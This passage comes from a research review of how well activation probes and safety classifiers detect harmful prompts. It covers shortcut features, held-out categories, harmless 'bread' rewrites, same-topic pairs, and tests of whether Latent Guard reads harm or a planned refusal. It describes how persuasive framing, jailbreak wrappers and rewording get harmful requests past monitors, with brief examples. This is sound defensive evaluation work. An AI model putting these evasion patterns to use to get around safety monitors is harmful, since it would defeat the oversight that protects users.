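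Islam and Surdeanu conclude that LEG doesn't rely on memorised topic words and has learned higher-level signals of unsafe behaviour. The disinformation result can't support this because another misinformation topic apparently stayed in training. The deleted topic covers "disseminating false or misleading information", but WildGuardMix has a separate topic for "causing material harm by disseminating misinformation", which wasn't among the four deleted.

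Fraud and violence also had related topics left in training. Many scams involve cyberattacks or other people's private information, and threats of violence overlap with hateful language. Copyright is the exception. A request for the full text of a novel involves no deceit, injury or hostility, and it reads much like an ordinary question about books. LEG's scores for marking unsafe words support this. With every topic in training, its F1 was 47.7 on copyright and at least 67.6 on every other topic, so copyright prompts seem to contain few words that identify them as unsafe.

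A second problem with the claim is that the held-out fraud prompts came from the same collection as the training prompts, so the two sets shared similar phrasing. An encoder could pass this test by flagging a common template, without detecting harm.

Another of Islam and Surdeanu's experiments hints at such habits. They masked the three words in each prompt that LEG most confidently marked as unsafe, then classified the prompt again. For LEG trained on WildGuardMix, this lowered F1 from 87.1 to 77.0 on WildGuardMix's own test prompts, but from 83.6 to 46.9 on AEGIS2.0, a different safety dataset. On familiar data, LEG has other cues to fall back on, and most of them don't seem to carry over. (Length may explain part of the difference, since three words are a small share of a long jailbreak and a large share of a one-line request.)

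LEG's classifications depend on more than alarming vocabulary. When trained on WildGuardMix, it wrongly flagged 5.6% of harmless XSTest prompts that contain such vocabulary, such as a question about killing a Python process. The same architecture trained on AEGIS2.0 wrongly flagged 40%, so the lower false-positive rate came mostly from the training data.

### Probes tested on unfamiliar datasets

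Fomin tested linear probes on four language models, using a benchmark of about 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets. Of these prompts, 47% are malicious. In ordinary cross-validation, Fomin mixed the datasets, trained on four-fifths of the prompts and tested on the rest. In the stricter test, Fomin held out one dataset at a time instead of a topic. The table gives AUROC.

| Language model | Cross-validation | Dataset held out |
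|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

With Llama, the chance that a malicious prompt scores below a benign one rises from 0.4% to 8.8%. A separate test set does not reveal this increase if it comes from the same sources as the training data. On the official test sets that six of the datasets provide, the Llama probe's AUROC was 0.997.

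Detection rates varied widely among the datasets behind these averages. The Llama probe flagged 91% of AdvBench but only 43% of HarmBench, although both consist of harmful requests. It also flagged 99% of InjecAgent, which contains malicious instructions hidden in the output of an AI agent's tools, while the probe on the smallest Qwen model flagged none of it.

The gap between the two tests was still 12.5 percentage points on five datasets that contain a real mixture of malicious and benign examples, so datasets with only one kind can't explain the whole loss.

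Part of the loss comes from the threshold. The detection rates above use a threshold of 0.5, but the best threshold ranged from 0.01 to 0.73 across held-out datasets. A team can't find the best threshold for a new dataset without labelled examples from it.

Detection also depends on which token the probe reads. When the probe read the final token of the chat template instead of the last token of the user's message, detection rose from 43% to 65% on HarmBench but fell from 71% to 29% on LLMail, a set of malicious emails. The gain on HarmBench shows that the language model represented useful information about that dataset that the first probe did not capture.

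Fomin also tried a rule closer to those that contrastive detectors use. It compares a prompt's Mahalanobis distances to the malicious and benign averages. The rule was 76.0% accurate on held-out datasets, compared with 81.8% for the linear probe, and it detected even fewer HarmBench prompts than the probe did.

### Dataset shortcuts and attempts to remove them

To see what the probes were using, Fomin trained others on features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. People can often interpret such a feature by reading the texts that activate it. Let wⱼ be the weight of feature j in a probe trained on every dataset, and wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ its weight in a probe trained without dataset i. The feature's retention is the lowest ratio over all the datasets:

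rⱼ = minᵢ wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / wⱼ

If a feature's weight is 2.0 in the full probe and 0.06 in a probe trained without one dataset, its retention is 0.03. Fomin found a feature with retention of about 0.03 that had looked like a good sign of malice because it was much more active on malicious prompts than on benign ones.

Fomin counts a feature as a dataset shortcut if its retention is at most 0.5. Among the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 were shortcuts for Llama (28%) and 22 for Gemma (44%). These shares depend heavily on the cutoff. For Llama, it would be 14% with a cutoff of 0.3 and 56% with 0.7.

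Some of these features may also be wrongly labelled as shortcuts. Mosscap supplies nearly all of the benchmark's password-extraction attacks, and six of Llama's shortcuts depend on it. A feature that responds to attempts to extract a password would lose its weight without Mosscap, even though it describes the attack and not the file it came from. The measure doesn't distinguish such a feature from one that recognises a file format. The distinction hardly matters for an unseen hazard, because a feature that works for only one attack is just as little help in detecting it.

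Deleting Llama's 14 shortcut features changed AUROC by only 0.1 percentage points because other features compensated, so Fomin doesn't claim that the shortcuts cause the gap. Information about a prompt's source is spread throughout the activations. A separate classifier identified the prompt's dataset from the autoencoder features 96.6% of the time, compared with 5.6% by chance.

Fomin then tried seven standard remedies. The table gives the change in overall performance on held-out datasets, in percentage points. The last row is for Gemma and the rest are for Llama.

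| Remedy | Change |
|---|---|
| Train the representation to hide the dataset's identity | +0.4 |
| Delete the 16 directions that best predict the dataset | −1.75 |
| Give small datasets much more weight | −1.0 |
| Give small datasets somewhat more weight | −0.5 |
| Balance the categories of attack | −0.8 |
| Balance malicious and benign examples | 0.0 |
| Delete the shortcut features | +0.7 |

None of them closes the gap. Deleting 16 directions is the most informative failure, because deleting 16 random ones made almost no difference (−0.02 points). About 9% of the length of the probe's weight vector lay within the deleted directions, compared with 0.4% expected by chance. The information that identifies a dataset therefore overlaps with the information the probe uses to detect attacks. The effects varied widely between datasets, with LLMail gaining 21 points and InjecAgent losing 34.

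Some overlap is unavoidable when so many datasets carry a single label. For example, a direction that separates AdvBench from Dolly, a set of ordinary instructions, also separates harmful from harmless. Pham and colleagues addressed the problem earlier, in the data itself, by rewriting the same cases in several formats to break the link between format and label.

### Direct harmful requests held out together

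Fomin's other test left a whole category of attack out of training. The figures are accuracy in per cent, which for the three malicious categories is mostly the share of attacks the probe flagged.

| Category | One dataset held out | Whole category held out |
|---|---|---|
| Direct harmful requests | 71.1 | 44.6 |
| Jailbreaks | 70.8 | 69.8 |
| Indirect prompt injections | 62.3 | 61.6 |
| Benign prompts | 94.2 | 90.5 |

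The direct requests come from AdvBench and HarmBench. Fomin attributes the fall to how close these two datasets are in activation space, where their average similarity is 0.625 to each other and 0.550 to other datasets. If only one is held out, the probe can learn about it from the other. Holding out both leaves no direct harmful requests in the training data, and the probe then misses more than half of them.

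Jailbreak detection hardly changes because Fomin never fully removed jailbreaks from training. The category contains two datasets, but several that Fomin classes as "mixed" also contain jailbreaks, and those stayed in. Instructions are hidden in quite different places across the injection datasets, such as emails, code and tool outputs, so training on one may help less in detecting another. Detection of LLMail even improved by 9.9 points when Fomin removed the other two injection datasets from training.

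The result for direct requests is more damaging than it first appears, because some of the harms were already in the training data. WildJailbreak stayed in training, and one of its prompts wraps a question about producing botulinum toxin in a conversation between two bots. The probe had therefore been trained on disguised dangerous requests but not on plain ones, which look a lot like the tens of thousands of ordinary questions and instructions in the benign datasets. It seems to have learned to associate malice partly with the disguise.

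WildJailbreak contributes only about 2,200 of the 105,000 prompts, so the probe had few examples from which to learn to detect disguised harm. A detector trained on more such prompts might do better. Llama Guard, which was trained mainly on conversational harms, flagged 97% of the same direct requests, so the task isn't difficult for a model with suitable training.

### What the studies with good transfer held out

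Other studies report much better results, which at first seem to contradict Fomin's. In *Safe-Unsafe Concept Separation Emerges from a Single Direction*, Ermellino, Malandri and colleagues (2026) tested linear probes in eight domains, including finance, law and education, and in 16 languages. With a three-billion-parameter Llama model, F1 was 0.99 in finance, 0.98 in law and 0.80 to 0.83 on social media, and ranged from about 0.75 to 0.83 across the languages.

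These figures show that the method works in many settings, but they don't measure transfer, because Ermellino and colleagues trained a new probe for each setting. They used 500 labelled prompts per domain and 200 per language, and chose the best layer for each probe. The "single direction" in the title means one direction per setting, and the main results don't include a finance probe tested on law. The probes beat several off-the-shelf guardrails, but those guardrails had no training on the domain in question.

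Ermellino and colleagues also report that moving activations along the probe's direction changes its classification from unsafe to safe, and they take this as evidence that the direction is causal. But they feed the altered activations back into the same probe. Moving a distance α against the probe's weight vector w lowers the probe's score by α‖w‖ whatever the direction represents. The change in classification is therefore guaranteed for a large enough α, and can't show that the direction represents harm in general.

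*Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (Mohammad and Bayazıt, 2026) tested its detector, HERALD, on other datasets. For each layer of a language model, HERALD finds the direction that best separates harmful from safe training prompts. It then measures how closely a new prompt's activation points in that direction at each layer. These measurements form a curve, and a tiny classifier classifies the prompt using seven properties of the curve, such as its final height and how steadily it rises.

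HERALD was trained on WildGuardMix and, with Llama as the language model, reached an F1 of 86.3 on that dataset's test prompts. Its average F1 on seven other collections was also 86.3, but scores ranged from 98.4 on SimpleSafetyTests and 97.6 on HarmBench to 69.5 on OpenAI's moderation data and 64.9 on ToxicChat, which consists of real conversations with a chatbot. Mohammad and Bayazıt suggest that the last two contain more implicit harm, and that WildGuardMix may not represent their styles well.

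HarmBench was a new dataset for both HERALD and Fomin's probe, but the probe caught only 43% of it. One likely reason HERALD did better is that its training set, WildGuardMix, covers a broad range of harms and includes both plain and disguised requests, so it already contained material similar to HarmBench's. When Mohammad and Bayazıt trained HERALD on another dataset, Aegis, its F1 on HarmBench fell by 12.7 points to 84.9. Neither version had trained on HarmBench, so the drop was due to the choice of training set alone.

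HERALD's best result, an F1 of 98.4 on WildJailbreak with the language model OLMo2, needs a similar qualification because WildJailbreak and WildGuardMix draw on a common source, as Mohammad and Bayazıt acknowledge. On 412 WildJailbreak prompts that share little wording with the training data and use attack strategies absent from it, F1 was 95.7. This is still very good and suggests that HERALD detects familiar harms well when the attack strategy is new.

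Losses are larger when the training set is narrower. *ForeSight* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model's activations just after the first word or word fragment of its answer to predict whether the answer will be harmful. Wang and colleagues trained the detector on each of five datasets in turn and tested it on the other four. With Llama, the average F1 was 73.1 on test prompts from the training dataset and 52.3 on the other datasets; with Qwen, it was 76.7 and 63.3. They emphasise that ForeSight transferred better than three rival detectors trained on the same data, but this is weak evidence that it transfers well. The task also differs from prompt classification, because a harmful request counts as harmless if the model gives a harmless answer. Some of the loss may therefore reflect differences between datasets in when the model refuses.

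LEG falls between these two. Islam and Surdeanu trained its largest version separately on each of three datasets, and average F1 dropped from 84.6 on the dataset used for training to 73.0 on the other two. The second figure may be slightly too high, because about a tenth of the AEGIS2.0 test prompts share at least 90% of their distinct content words with some prompt in WildGuardMix's training data.

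None of these dataset transfers removed a category of harm from training, so, like JDPI's, they provide little evidence about unseen hazards. LEG's topic test removed topics but is limited by using the same collection for training and testing. A stricter experiment would test on topics left out of training, using a different collection.

### Distance from the training categories

Researchers held out a whole group of unsafe prompts in seven cases, counting LEG's four topics and Fomin's three categories of attack. The score fell by no more than a point in five of them and by about 25 points in the other two, copyright and direct harmful requests. The simplest explanation is that the score held up when similar prompts remained in training. Training still included a topic very similar to disinformation, topics related to fraud and violence, and, when one kind of jailbreak was held out, other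 jailbreaks. It had no topic obviously related to copyright, and the prompts related to direct requests had been removed.

Unseen harmful requests can differ from the training data in form as well as subject matter. Many of the direct requests probably concerned the same harms as the jailbreaks still in training, yet the probe missed them because their form was different. Detection also depends on how closely a harmful request resembles the safe examples. A request for a copyrighted book resembles a harmless request for a book, and a blunt question about firearms is phrased like a question about hardwood. This is the text version of the familiarity trap in image recognition.

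A harm can also be represented very differently from the others even when it isn't held out of training. In HERALD's curves for Llama, the score rises from one layer to the next 58% of the time for social stereotypes, much closer to the 49% for benign prompts than to the 83% for jailbreaks. Stereotypes were also LEG's weakest topic, with an F1 of 77.4, even when every topic was included in training. Mohammad and Bayazıt take this to mean that one direction per layer is too few for diffuse harms. A safety embedding that maps every hazard to a single pole would face the same difficulty.

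This reasoning was done after the results were known and rests on seven cases. None of these studies measured a category's distance from the others and then used it to predict the effect of removing that category, though a team with labelled data could do this with little effort. Copyright was also harder than the other removed topics even before it was removed, so distance may not explain its whole decline.

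Similarity between training and test datasets doesn't guarantee that a probe will generalize, either. HarmBench and AdvBench are close by Fomin's measure. The probe caught 91% of AdvBench when trained on HarmBench's 400 prompts and the other datasets, but it missed 57% of HarmBench when AdvBench was in training and HarmBench was left out. HarmBench includes requests that depend on accompanying context, which AdvBench lacks, and two datasets can be similar on average even when a large group of prompts in one resembles nothing in the other.

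## Matched and reworded prompts that separate meaning from wording

A dataset left out of training usually contains both new harms and new wording, so when a probe fails on it, researchers can't tell which caused the failure. They can separate the two with matched pairs and reworded prompts. In a matched pair, the second prompt removes the harm but keeps most of the wording, so a score that tracks harm should fall. Rewording a prompt while keeping the harm should leave that score unchanged.

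The most complete experiments of this kind test activation probes and other ordinary classifiers. Researchers have run only partial versions on contrastive detectors. For example, Liu and colleagues used safe rewrites of image prompts, and Qiu and Li tested JDPI on harmless conversations that contain toxic vocabulary.

### Harmless rewrites that probes still flag

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on seven language models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. Each probe learned to separate one collection of harmful prompts from one of ordinary prompts, and was over 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the same two collections.

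The probes did much worse on other collections. Those trained on harmful questions from BeaverTails and ordinary instructions from Alpaca flagged between 11% and 31% of HarmBench and between 12% and 43% of AdvBench. Those trained with ForbiddenQuestions as the harmful collection flagged at most 8% of HarmBench and 15% of AdvBench.

Wang and colleagues then trained a naive Bayes classifier using only counts of words and short phrases. On test prompts from the training collections, it was 84% to 100% accurate, and usually above 95%. The collections are therefore easy to tell apart by vocabulary, and a high score on them is no evidence that a probe represents anything deeper. The comparison can't show that the probes used vocabulary, since two classifiers can agree for different reasons.

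The rewrites are better evidence. GPT-4o replaced the harmful content of each prompt with something harmless and kept its grammar and length, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Across three language models and four collections of harmful prompts, probes trained on the original prompts flagged 63% to 92% of the harmless rewrites as unsafe. Most of these rewrites were probably near-copies of unsafe prompts in the probes' training data, which makes the test unusually hard, but scores that depended mainly on harmful content should still have dropped when that content was removed.

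Wang and colleagues then had GPT-4o paraphrase the harmless rewrites to remove the phrasing of the originals, and the probes flagged between 0% and 17% of them. They conclude that the phrasing had caused the earlier flags, which is very likely right. But the same kind of probe also failed to flag most harmful prompts from other collections, so it may miss almost anything with unfamiliar phrasing. They did not paraphrase the harmful originals, which would have shown whether harmfulness affected the probes' scores at all.

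Individual words mattered too. The probes flagged 40% to 80% of the harmless XSTest prompts, with their alarming vocabulary.

The language models can still recognise harm when asked directly: three models tested by Wang and colleagues correctly judged the safety of at least 96.5% of AdvBench and HarmBench prompts and 99.8% of ordinary instructions. The reported results don't include the bread prompts. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) uses this ability by adding a 29-token instruction to classify the user's message and probing the model's activations after it, which consistently improved detection. Most of the improvement in ranking came from the format of a classification task, even when the instruction named meaningless classes. Naming the real classes, malicious and benign, further improved detection at low false-alarm rates. An ordinary probe may therefore miss a harm partly because nothing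 has prompted the model to assess whether the request is harmful by the point where the probe reads its activations.

### Shifted thresholds and missing negatives

A defender of probes has two good replies to the bread result. The first is that low accuracy at a fixed threshold can come from a poor ranking, a misplaced threshold, or both. Suppose a probe gives ordinary instructions a score of −2, bread prompts 3 and bomb prompts 5, and flags anything above 1. It flags every bread prompt, so its accuracy on them is zero. But it ranks every bomb prompt above every bread prompt, and a threshold of 4 would separate them perfectly.

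Wang and colleagues report accuracy without AUROC, so their figures on the rewrites can't rule out a good ranking with a badly placed threshold. Their results on other collections partly rule it out, because they show that the ranking was at fault as well as the threshold. A probe that ranks prompts well might miss most harmful ones if its threshold is badly placed, but it should then flag hardly any harmless ones. The probe on the smallest Qwen model, trained on BeaverTails, flagged 10.5% of HarmBench and 18.6% of the harmless Dolly prompts, so its AUROC can be at most 0.83, whatever happens at other thresholds. In 9 of the 14 combinations of language model and training set, the probe flagged a smaller share of HarmBench than of Dolly.

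The other reply is that the probes weren't trained to ignore phrasing. Alpaca contains no safe prompts worded like the harmful ones, so a rule based on phrasing fits the training labels as well as a rule based on harm. On this view, Wang and colleagues mostly measured a fixable flaw in the training data.

*Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) describes one such repair for probes that detect prompt injections. In the usual training data, attacks differ from harmless text in position and formatting. The repaired set matches each formatted attack with a clean example that has the same position and tool output but no injected instruction. It also adds a harmless example that has the attack's formatting but makes an innocent request. With these additions, position and formatting no longer reveal the label.

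### Pairs on the same topic

Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, cite a July 2026 experiment relevant to both replies. It used pairs of harmful and harmless requests with the same topic and a similar form, and measured ranking as well as accuracy.

The probe in this experiment was a single direction, from the average activation of harmless prompts to that of harmful ones. On broad collections of prompts, it separated the two almost perfectly, with an AUROC of at least 0.996 on three language models. On 163 same-topic pairs, its AUROC was between 0.59 and 0.69, too low for any threshold to separate harmful from harmless prompts well. A threshold low enough to catch 95% of the harmful requests let through only 8% to 22% of the harmless ones.

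The score did respond to harm, though. The harmful request scored higher than the harmless one in 66% to 85% of pairs. AUROC can still be low because the score varies more with topic than with harm. Suppose the harmful and harmless requests score 8 and 7 in a pair about explosives, and 4 and 3 in a pair about tax. Both pairs are in the right order, but the harmless question about explosives scores above the harmful one about tax, so any threshold that catches both harmful requests also flags the harmless question about explosives.

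A later version of the experiment used 70 new pairs and five language models, with similar results. The probes ranked 83% to 93% of the pairs correctly, with AUROC between 0.70 and 0.86. Thresholds carried over from the broad collections caught at least 94% of the harmful requests but also flagged 69% to 99% of their harmless counterparts. The same thresholds had produced few false alarms on XSTest, so a good result on one set of tricky harmless prompts doesn't guarantee a good result on another.

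In the earlier version, probes trained on some matched pairs and tested on others reached an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.93, so the activations do contain information that distinguishes the two prompts in a pair. This supports the reply about missing negatives. But language models had written the pairs in batches, and when the test pairs came from a batch absent from training, AUROC fell to between 0.66 and 0.78. A word-frequency classifier fell from about 0.85 to below 0.61 in the same comparison. Both had apparently learned patterns specific to the model or template that produced the text. The pair-trained probes also flagged at least 80% of the harmless XSTest prompts, which makes them unusable on ordinary traffic as they stand.

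A probe trained on matched pairs got the highest score in the later version, an AUROC of 0.99 on one language model. Another detector came close without training on any of the pairs. It was trained on about 3,000 harmful and harmless requests in 43 categories, and it gave less weight to directions in which activations normally vary a lot, much as the Mahalanobis distance does. On three language models, it ranked all 70 pairs correctly and reached an AUROC of 0.95 to 0.97. It differed from the simple direction in several ways, so the experiment can't show which of them helped. The detector caught fewer harmful requests in the other sets of pairs, and still flagged some of the harmless twins among the 70. Even so, the simple direction evidently didn't fail because of a fixed limit on what a detector can find in activations.

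### Latent Guard on 2,248 reworded prompts

Mishra and colleagues ran the largest of these tests, on 15 open language models. Their main target was the activation monitor called Latent Guard, by Zhao, Huang and colleagues, in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025). At each layer ℓ of a language model, it compares a prompt's activation h with the average activation of harmful training prompts, μ⁺, and of harmless ones, μ⁻, and it averages the result over all L + 1 layers:

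score = (1/(L + 1)) · Σ_ℓ [cos(h_ℓ, μ⁺_ℓ) − cos(h_ℓ, μ⁻_ℓ)]

A positive score means that the prompt is closer to the harmful average, and Latent Guard flags it. Many contrastive detectors use a similar rule, but Latent Guard applies it to activations that were not trained to separate safe from unsafe. The monitor needs only about 200 examples and adds almost no computation when the model runs. Zhao and colleagues report that on the Qwen2 model it was 75% accurate on harmful prompts disguised with persuasive arguments, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3.

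Mishra and colleagues rebuilt Latent Guard and assembled a test set whose surface points to the wrong label:

- 662 harmful requests in slang, dialect, technical language, misspelled text or the form of a question
- 750 harmful requests inside an argument that makes them sound legitimate
- 300 harmful and 300 harmless requests inside the same kind of jailbreak wrapper
- 236 ordinary instructions with one or two words made to sound violent or criminal, such as a request for synonyms for "happy" that the user can "murder" in an essay

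On ordinary test prompts, every activation monitor had an AUROC of at least 0.998. On the reworded set, Latent Guard's AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.71 across the 15 models, with a median of 0.62. A word-frequency classifier, which uses only the text, reached 0.75 and scored higher than Latent Guard on every model.

The word-frequency classifier had an advantage in that comparison, because it trained on 2,000 examples of each class and Latent Guard on about 100. But Latent Guard still reached only 0.65 when it trained on the same 4,000 examples. All the detectors in the table trained on this larger set except Llama Guard 3, which Mishra and colleagues used as released. The last column gives the share of harmful prompts each detector catches when it flags as many harmless prompts as the language model refuses, typically 4.5%. The figures are medians.

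| Detector | AUROC | Harmful prompts caught |
|---|---|---|
| Latent Guard (Zhao and colleagues) | 0.65 | 24% |
| Linear probe | 0.81 | 32% |
| Small neural probe | 0.81 | 36% |
| Word-frequency classifier | 0.75 | 24% |
| Sentence embedding, linear classifier | 0.79 | 33% |
| Sentence embedding, small neural network | 0.81 | 35% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.81 | 40% |

The language models refused 32% of the harmful prompts, so a probe did about as well as checking for refusals at the same false-alarm rate. It also did about as well as a classifier on top of a general-purpose sentence encoder, which is far smaller than most of the language models and was trained contrastively on ordinary sentence pairs. The encoder's result is the closest this experiment comes to evidence about contrastive embeddings. It suggests that such an embedding retains roughly as much usable information about harm as a probe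 finds in a language model. The experiment doesn't show whether further contrastive training on "safe" and "unsafe" labels would add to that information or destroy some of it.

A linear probe beats Latent Guard by 0.16 AUROC, partly because it reads one well-chosen layer instead of averaging them all, and partly because it learns a direction instead of taking the difference between two averages. Mishra and colleagues found that taking the difference between averages at one layer raised AUROC from 0.65 to 0.74, and learning the direction raised it to 0.81. The learned direction was practically identical to the difference between averages with 200 training examples, and became different only with thousands. The larger training set also included many harmless requests that sound harmful, which a team would need to teach a detector to tell such requests from harmful ones.

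Mishra and colleagues chose the rewordings to mislead, but the word-frequency classifier still scored 0.75, well above chance. Most of the harmful and harmless prompts in the set also come from different sources. Some of the probes' 0.81 may therefore depend on wording too.

The jailbreak wrappers allow a stricter comparison because the same wrapping surrounds harmful and harmless requests. A detector's total error is the share of wrapped harmful prompts it misses plus the share of wrapped harmless prompts it flags. Random guessing gives a total of 1. Latent Guard's total was between 0.78 and 0.96, depending on the language model. On some models it let most of the wrapped prompts through, harmful or not, and on others it flagged most of them. Llama Guard 3's total was 0.50.

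### A judgment of harm or a plan to refuse

A chatbot that has read a harmful request may be about to refuse it, and a monitor that reads its activations could be detecting the coming refusal. Such a monitor would look good on any test where the model refuses harmful requests, and it would fail when an attacker, or a new kind of harm, gets past the model's training. Mishra and colleagues write a monitor's score on language model m as a mixture:

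s(x) = a · J(x) + b · P(x) + noise

J is a judgment of the request, based on features such as its topic and the act it asks for. P rises with the probability that this particular model will refuse. The values of a and b cannot be read directly from the scores, because harm and refusal go together on most prompts. Looking at prompts on which language models disagree solves this problem.

Take the prompts that model A refuses and model B answers, or the reverse. Let π_AB be the AUROC with which A's monitor predicts A's refusals on these prompts, and π_BA the AUROC with which B's monitor predicts B's. The test statistic is

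Π = π_AB + π_BA − 1

If both monitors measure the same property of the request, they can't both predict their own model's refusals, because B refuses exactly the prompts that A answers. A shared score that predicts A's refusals with an AUROC of 0.7 must predict B's with 0.3, so Π is 0. If each monitor does predict its own model's refusals, with an AUROC of 0.75 for A and 0.70 for B, Π is 0.45. Mishra and colleagues measured about that value for the most direct sign of a planned refusal, the probability that the model's reply will open with a word such as "Sorry".

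The answer depended on where the monitor read the activations. Zhao and colleagues reported that models represent harm at the last token of the user's instruction and refusal at the last token of the chat template, the fixed text between the instruction and the reply. On the reworded prompts, Latent Guard's Π was 0.05 at the end of the instruction, where its designers place it, and 0.42 at the end of the template. So Latent Guard mostly measures something about the request at the end of the instruction, although not very well, and mostly measures what the model is about to do at the end of the template.

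With the threshold set as before, Latent Guard caught 44% of the harmful prompts at the second position, compared with 23% at the end of the instruction. All 38 readers (combinations of a scoring method, a position and a training set) showed the same pattern. Every reader with a Π of at least 0.25 beat the model's own refusals, by a median of 4 to 10 percentage points, and no reader with a lower Π clearly did.

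Part of that gain is an artefact, because Mishra and colleagues counted a reply as a refusal only if it contained a phrase from a fixed list. They had another language model check 135 replies that lacked these phrases, all to harmful prompts. Only 13 gave harmful help, and most of the others were partial answers, sanitised answers or refusals in other words. The monitor therefore gets credit for catching many prompts that the chatbot had handled reasonably well.

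A detector that depends on planned refusal can miss unseen hazards. If safety training never covered psychological abuse and the model answers the request about moving small things around a girlfriend's flat, there is no planned refusal to detect. A detector that reads a judgment of harm could still catch the request, but the readers that came closest to such a judgment were no better than a text classifier at ranking the whole reworded set.

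Mishra and colleagues acknowledge a limitation of the disagreement test. If all the models tend to refuse certain prompts, a monitor could follow that shared tendency and still have a Π of 0. The study also tested only single positions and simple classifiers, so it would have missed a judgment encoded across many tokens.

### Persuasively framed requests

Probes at the end of the instruction clearly beat sentence embeddings on the 750 persuasively framed prompts, which give a harmful request a respectable purpose. One prompt says that effective fraud prevention requires understanding how fraud works, then asks how to commit it. Gemma-3-12B responded with techniques for fabricating invoices. The 15 models refused a median of 5% of the persuasively framed prompts.

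With 2,000 training examples of each class, the linear probe ranked framed requests about as well as plain ones, and its AUROC on framed requests was 0.11 higher than a linear classifier's on sentence embeddings. The advantage appeared in all 15 models. A language model apparently represents what the user is asking for even when the request comes with a justification, and a probe can learn to read that representation. But framing lowered Latent Guard's AUROC by 0.10 to 0.37, and more training data didn't help.

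This seems to contradict the 75% that Zhao and colleagues reported on persuasive prompts, but most of the conflict comes from where the threshold is set. When Mishra and colleagues set thresholds on ordinary harmless prompts, with about 1% false alarms, their probe flagged 72% of the framed harmful requests that the models had answered. At the same threshold, the probe also flagged 35% of the harmless reworded prompts, and Latent Guard flagged 30% at its own threshold. A monitor can therefore look robust to disguised harmful requests because it flags the disguising wording, even in harmless prompts.

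Llama Guard 3 had the opposite problem. Framing hardly changed its ranking of requests (AUROC fell by at most 0.03), but it pushed the scores of harmful requests below the alarm threshold. After framing, Llama Guard flagged only 11% of the requests it had flagged in plain form. Its poor score in the comparison by Zhao and colleagues may therefore be weak evidence about what it represents. The reply about thresholds is correct in this case. A team that looked only at accuracy would have drawn the wrong conclusion about both detectors.

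Mishra and colleagues are more cautious about the probes' second advantage. With the threshold set only on the 236 alarming but harmless instructions, the share of harmful prompts caught by probes trained on the large set was about 50 percentage points higher than the share the models refused. The sentence-embedding network gained only 3 points from the same training examples. The probes had learned to discount alarming words, but the linear probe now raised false alarms on jailbreak wrappers instead. At the same threshold, it flagged 59% of the harmless requests inside those wrappers, while the models refused 4%.

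### Alarming words in both classes

If a training set uses the same alarming words in safe and unsafe prompts, a probe can't rely on those words to tell them apart. For this reason, Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes on XSTest. XSTest pairs "How can I kill a Python process?" with "How can I kill a person?", and most of its 450 prompts have similar counterparts. Tsatsos divided the prompts into eight groups by the source of confusion, such as homonyms, figures of speech or historical events, and tested each probe on a group left out of its training.

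On four base models (language models not yet trained as chatbots), the probes' AUROC was 0.88 to 0.93. The best text-only classifier reached 0.73 and scored below the probe in every group on every model. Wang and colleagues' finding that word counts do as well as probes therefore depends on training and test sets in which the wording predicts the label.

But the probes' advantage over the text classifier shrank when Tsatsos applied them to a second dataset, OR-Bench. Their AUROC fell to between 0.67 and 0.84, and the text classifier's fell to 0.64. For one of the four models, the probe was only 0.03 better than the text classifier. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 59% to 81% of the toxic prompts, 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sound harmful, and at most 3% of ordinary instructions. The probes evidently respond in large part to whether a prompt sounds harmful.

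The threshold again failed to carry over. A threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench. OR-Bench's labels come from automated moderation, so labeling errors may explain some of the drop, but hardly all of it.

Tsatsos mainly asked whether a probe still works after a developer trains its base model further. He applied each probe unchanged to two successors of its base model, a chatbot and a reasoning model trained on the outputs of a stronger one. The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one had rotated by 17° to 35°, but AUROC on XSTest changed by no more than 0.03. Further training largely preserves whatever these probes detect, including shortcuts. On the reasoning models, the probes flagged even more of the harmless prompts that sound harmful, between 38% and 68%.

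### New wording for familiar harms

These experiments mostly put familiar harms into new words. Mishra and colleagues made sure that rewrites of the same prompt didn't appear in both the training and test sets, but they didn't remove any category of harm from training. XSTest's eight groups differ much more in how a prompt misleads than in the harm it asks about. Failing such tests is strong evidence that a probe lacks a general concept of hazard. If it can't distinguish a prompt about a bomb from one about a loaf of bread when the phrasing is otherwise the same, it has no reliable concept of harm to apply to psychological abuse. Passing would be weaker evidence that it has a general concept, because a probe could pass with separate, accurate concepts of each familiar harm.

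The July 2026 experiment on same-topic pairs came closest to the missing test. In one comparison, probes trained on pairs from all but one category of danger had to separate harmful requests from their harmless counterparts in the remaining category. AUROC was 0.82 to 0.89, not far below the 0.89 to 0.93 with all categories in training. However, the left-out pairs came from the same generation batches as the training pairs, and leaving out a batch hurt the probes' performance more than leaving out a category. Without this overlap, the result would be the best evidence so far that a detector can learn a distinction between harmful and harmless requests that extends to a new category.

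## Evidence from inside language models on whether harm is one concept

If a probe trained on several hazards can separate harmful from harmless requests about a hazard it wasn't trained on, the language model may represent them all partly with a shared feature. A detector that found this feature could flag psychological abuse after training only on fraud, weapons and hate speech. If the model instead had a separate feature for each harm, training on those three would barely help a detector recognize abuse.

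Researchers have looked for a feature shared across kinds of harm by reading language models' activations, altering those activations, and deleting some of the models' weights. None of this work involves safety embeddings, but a safety encoder usually starts from a pretrained model. If that model had a shared harm feature, contrastive training could build on it, though the encoder might still learn to rely on phrasing.

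### Readable, shared and causal features

Three claims are easy to confuse. A harm is readable if a linear probe can distinguish it from safe content. Several harms share a direction if one direction in activation space separates all of them from safe content. A direction is causal if changing the activations along it changes what the model does.

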